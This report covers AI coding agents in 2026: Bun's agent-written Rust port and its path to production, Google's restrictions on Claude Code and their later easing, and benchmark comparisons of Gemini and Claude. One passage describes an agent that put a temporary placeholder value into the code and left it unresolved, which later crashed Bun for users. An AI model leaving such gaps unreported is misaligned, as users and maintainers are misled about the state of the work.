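The Copilot runtime gives the best available estimate of how long it takes to build a production-grade system of this general kind once people have decided what it should do. GitHub took about three and a half months, with a lead engineer, a supporting team and more capable models than Dogan had in January. That is much shorter than Toub's estimate of a year or two, but thousands of times longer than an hour. A distributed orchestrator might take even longer, because it also has to coordinate machines that fail independently.

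### From a first draft to production

Sumner published an hourly record of the changes to Bun, which shows that writing the first draft was a small part of the work. The agents made their first commit, or saved set of changes, at about seven in the morning on 4 May. By four that afternoon they had added about 758,000 lines, nearly as many as the finished port contains, but none of the code worked yet.

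They spent almost ten more days getting it to compile and pass the tests. Making the new program compile in separate parts revealed about 16,000 errors. In the first run on Bun's automated testing service, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. The first nine hours were about 4% of the time between the first commit and the merge. Dogan's hour covers a similar stage of the work, although her prototype was much smaller and may already have run.

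Anthropic switched Claude Code to the new Bun in a version released on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge on 14 May. After the merge, Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of security review with a Claude tool and fixed what it found. They also set up continuous fuzzing of the code that reads files, which had run 100 billion times by July and led to about 15 further fixes. Willison noted in July that the new version was still available only in early builds for people willing to test them, not in a regular Bun release.

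Even so, Bun is strong evidence that agents can make more than toys. The port is production-grade by any ordinary standard, because it fixes old faults and works for people who don't know it happened. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from the port in the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which shows that the new code had reached users. Anthropic's measurements show that Claude Code now starts about 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner writes that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version of Bun used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609.

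GitHub's port supports the same conclusion, but the outside evidence for it is weaker. Ordinary companies are also using agents for rewrites, though more slowly. Engineer's Codex reports that six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks, and that X rebuilt its web app in under six months with help from agents.

The compiler and vinext give more support to the sceptics. Both passed many tests, but Carlini warns that his compiler can't yet replace a real one, and Cloudflare told its customers to be cautious. Carlini, who used to test companies' security by breaking into their software, worries that people will see an autonomous system's tests pass and "assume the job is done, when this is rarely the case".

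One of Bun's 19 faults shows why he is right to worry. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the Zig version had room for about 8.4 million. An agent lacked one of the numbers that set this limit, so it used a temporary value and left a comment that a later stage should replace it, but nobody did. The new limit of 270,272 names was enough for nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux but too low for some users' projects, and Bun crashed on them.

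## What Google did about Claude and its own coding tools

At the start of 2026, most Google engineers couldn't have tried a rebuild like Sumner's on the company's own code, because Google allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects, as Dogan had mentioned on X. The Decoder reported that she also said Google was working hard on its own models and harness. By November, Google had given all its engineers access to a Claude model and had caught up with Anthropic on one independent test of coding agents.

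### The ban and its exceptions

The restriction was older than Dogan's post. Telecom Live's *Google tells software engineers that they need permission to…* describes a June email, probably from 2025, in which Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, told staff to use only Google's internal AI models for coding. They also needed management's approval to use outside AI tools for other tasks.

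According to an April 2026 Bloomberg report, reprinted in The Star as *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), Google barred most employees from using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns, but employees with a business case could request an exception. Three former employees said some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used Claude Code, including people working on Gemini. Dogan didn't mention such exceptions in her short answer on X. She may have left them out, or Google may have added some between January and April.

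Google was pressing its engineers to use AI. One former employee said that performance reviews took AI use into account, but that engineers often hit limits on the internal coding tools because teams were competing for computing power. Some engineers preferred Claude Code, while others struggled to adopt AI coding at all.

Outsiders and Google disagreed about how widely its engineers had adopted coding agents. Willison (2026) reproduces an exchange from 13 April that began with a post by Steve Yegge, a former Google programmer. Citing a friend at the company, Yegge wrote that about 20% of Google's engineers used agents heavily, 20% refused to use them, and the other 60% still relied on chat tools. A reply on Google's behalf said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week and had access to "orchestrators, agent loops, virtual SWE teams". A week later, Yegge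 wrote that other Google employees had contacted him anonymously and broadly agreed with him.

Both accounts could be accurate, because someone who runs an agent once a week counts towards Google's 40,000 but isn't a heavy user. The reply also shows that Google's engineers had orchestrators of some kind by April, though it doesn't say whether Dogan's team built any of them.

### Up to $40 billion for a rival

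On 24 April, Anthropic announced that Google had committed $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, and would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (Sophia and Kachwala, 2026) reports that Amazon had promised up to $25 billion a few days earlier. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion that month, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Claude Code had become popular with developers.

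So only a quarter of Google's $40 billion was certain. According to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), Google would also support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. As an investor, Google would gain from Claude's success, even as its own coding tools competed with Claude. This was already true on a smaller scale in January, because Google had put billions into Anthropic by then. That partly answers the Hacker News user who wondered whether Google stood to gain from Dogan's praise.

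### Six coding products and a late model

Google had several coding tools of its own. The Star lists Gemini Code Assist, Gemini CLI, AI Studio, Firebase Studio, Jules and Antigravity, a coding platform that Google launched in 2025 after paying $2.4 billion for talent and technology from the start-up Windsurf. DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Labs, Android and the company's core engineering group were promoting AI coding in different ways.

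Kathy Korevec, who ran Jules until she left for OpenAI in April, described "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways" and blamed the system rather than the people. Dogan's account of several orchestrators without a clear winner sounds similar. Korevec was talking about products for developers and had just joined a competitor, but her account makes it more believable that several Google teams built similar systems in parallel. Former employees also described a clash between AI researchers who wanted to move quickly and senior engineers with strict standards for code, which would slow agreement on any shared design.

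In April, Google began combining its internal tools under Antigravity. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, led the work with the main engineering organisation. DeepMind set up a new coding team under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud, and co-founder Sergey Brin was directly involved in a coding "strike team". *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Brin urged DeepMind to turn its models into "primary developers" of code and saw better coding as a step towards AI that improves itself.

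Google announced Antigravity 2.0 on 19 May, the day before it released AX. Tech Jack Solutions describes Antigravity 2.0 as a platform that would replace Gemini CLI and orchestrate several agents. Within about five months of Dogan's post, Google was offering developers a product that did some of what her prototype was meant to do.

The models took longer, although Google had started the year well. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro topped a general index of model ability at launch and set a record on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Yet The Star quotes a start-up founder who said many engineers were switching between Claude Code and Codex and often didn't consider Google. Developers choose a whole tool, so a model's strong benchmark score wasn't enough to attract them.

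Google planned to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but had still not released it in September. The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* cites Bloomberg's interviews with ten current and former employees, who said the model had fallen short of internal goals in coding. The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) names Jonas Adler, who had worked on Google's coding effort, as one of four Gemini researchers to choose Anthropic within a week. On 5 August, Google announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that the change came amid late models, departures and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic.

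Google made faster progress with Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models, because it could test changes to them with less computing power. It released four Flash models between May and 2 September. The last, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but it passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether an agent can turn a short request into a working change to existing software. Claude Opus 5 passed about the same share, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about a fifth as much per task.

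### The September decision

About two weeks later, Business Insider reported that Google had opened Claude Opus 5 to engineers across the company. IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, explains that DeepMind staff and some people on high-priority projects were already allowed to use Claude, while everyone else generally had to use Gemini.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*, writes that a Google spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use selected outside models in Antigravity for specialised work. According to IT之家, the spokesperson said that Gemini remained the primary model for internal development and that Google set quotas on the use of other models. Each engineer had a personal allowance of Claude. The reports don't give its size, so it is hard to tell whether engineers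 could use Claude all day or only for occasional difficult tasks.

The decision covered a Claude model running in Google's harness, whereas Dogan had tested Claude Code, for which Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness. 商傳媒's *Google 開放工程師使用 Claude AI 模型整合趨勢挑戰內部自研* (2026) interprets the change as ending Google's general restrictions on outside tools such as Claude Code and Codex, but Google promised only to allow outside models inside Antigravity. An engineer who preferred Claude Code for its harness may still have needed an exception.

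This arrangement benefits Google because its engineers keep using Antigravity and finding its faults, even when Claude writes the code. Google can also control which files and systems the agent reaches, which might ease the security concerns behind the ban. Google hasn't given either benefit as its reason for the arrangement.

Amazon had already taken a similar step in November 2025, when its leaders told staff that the company didn't plan to support additional outside coding tools and pushed them to use its own agent, Kiro. The Pragmatic Engineer explains that Amazon wanted to improve Kiro. Developers complained, partly because Amazon's cloud division sold access to Claude Code. One asked why customers should trust a tool that Amazon hadn't approved for its own staff.

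Amazon went further than Google in 2026 by letting its engineers use both Claude Code and Codex, which rival its own tool, Kiro. Tangermann, in *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn’t Good Enough*, reports that Amazon said 83% of its engineers still leaned towards Kiro. Google also sells Claude, which put it in the same awkward position, and it expanded that business in October. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, announced that customers could now choose a version of the service that Anthropic runs itself.

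### Whether Dogan's post changed the policy

Google changed its rule eight months after Dogan's post, but there is no good evidence that the post caused the change. The Star's April article doesn't mention her. Neither do IT之家 and 商傳媒 in their accounts of the September decision, which cite competition in AI coding and engineers' frustration with Gemini's limits. IT之家 adds that the frustration worsened because Google was pushing staff to become more productive with AI while reserving Claude for certain teams.

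These explanations fit the timing better, because the complaints were still growing in spring and summer, when the flagship model was late and the post was months old. The explanations aren't proven either, since they come mostly from unnamed employees, and Google said only that outside models would support specialised uses. 商傳媒 also describes the decision as extending the partnership with Anthropic. The investment may have made an agreement easier, but Google had owned a stake in Anthropic while it kept the ban, so the partnership can't be the whole explanation.

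Dogan's post could still have influenced people inside Google. Millions saw a principal engineer praise a tool that most of her colleagues couldn't use at work, and some of them may have cited the post when they asked for access. Confirming that it had any influence would require a statement from someone involved in the decision.

### Where Gemini stood in November

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks up to 18 November. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked one of them second to Claude Opus 5.5 on its Coding Agent Index and noted that Google had "historically underperformed in this area". Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) rated Neon level with Anthropic's best public models.

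The table compares Google's models with Claude on the coding tests since September. Each score is for a model running in a particular harness. On the Coding Agent Index, the harness was Antigravity's terminal version for Google and Claude Code for Anthropic. Artificial Analysis didn't report coding costs in its October article.

| Month | Test | Google's result | Claude's result | Google's cost per task | Claude's cost per task |
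|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | DeepSWE v1.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 74% | Opus 5, about 74% | $2.36 | $11.84 |
| October | Coding Agent Index | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Opus 5.5, 62 | | |
| November | Coding Agent Index | Gemini 4 Neon, 59 | Opus 5.5, 58 | $6.86 | $12.61 |
| November | Coding Agent Index | Gemini 4 Neon, 59 | Fable 5.2, 58 | $6.86 | $15.47 |

The October and November scores aren't directly comparable. Carbon fell from 59 to 55 and Opus 5.5 from 62 to 58, which suggests that Artificial Analysis changed the test or its scoring. The gap between those two models stayed at about three points, so Neon does seem to have closed it. Its one-point lead is too small to mean much, so the result is best treated as a tie.

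The cost difference is much clearer. Neon cost 54% as much per task as Opus 5.5 and 44% as much as Fable 5.2. All three ran at high effort settings, which make a model reason for longer, and the difference could change at everyday settings.

The index can't separate the model from the harness it runs in. Neon might have scored lower in Claude Code, or Opus 5.5 higher in Antigravity, where Google's engineers have been using Claude since September. The test also doesn't cover Google's own code and internal systems, where its engineers had found AI tools hardest to use.

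A second evaluation, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), was less favorable, calling Neon "an impressive improvement from Google but still overrated". Its benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, and software engineering is only one of them. The verdict therefore applies to the model in general and doesn't contradict its coding score.

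By the end of November, Antigravity had become a tool for coordinating models as well as for coding. 凤凰网's *谷歌Antigravity转向多模型协作* (2026) describes how Google divides the work among three Gemini 4 models. Neon handles everyday coding, Carbon does complex reasoning and checks results, and Hydrogen carries out tasks quickly. A feature called Orchestrator switches between models during a job. It might use Carbon to analyze a program's architecture and write a plan, then use Hydrogen to write the code, update its dependencies and run the tests.

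In Google's own tests, the new approach completed tasks 19% faster and used 24% less of a user's quota. These figures don't measure code quality, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that dividing up the work doesn't guarantee better code.

Google removed two older Gemini models from Antigravity on 30 November to free computing power for the newer ones. It kept Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Google had made both Claude models available to eligible cloud customers and developers in October, according to GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026).
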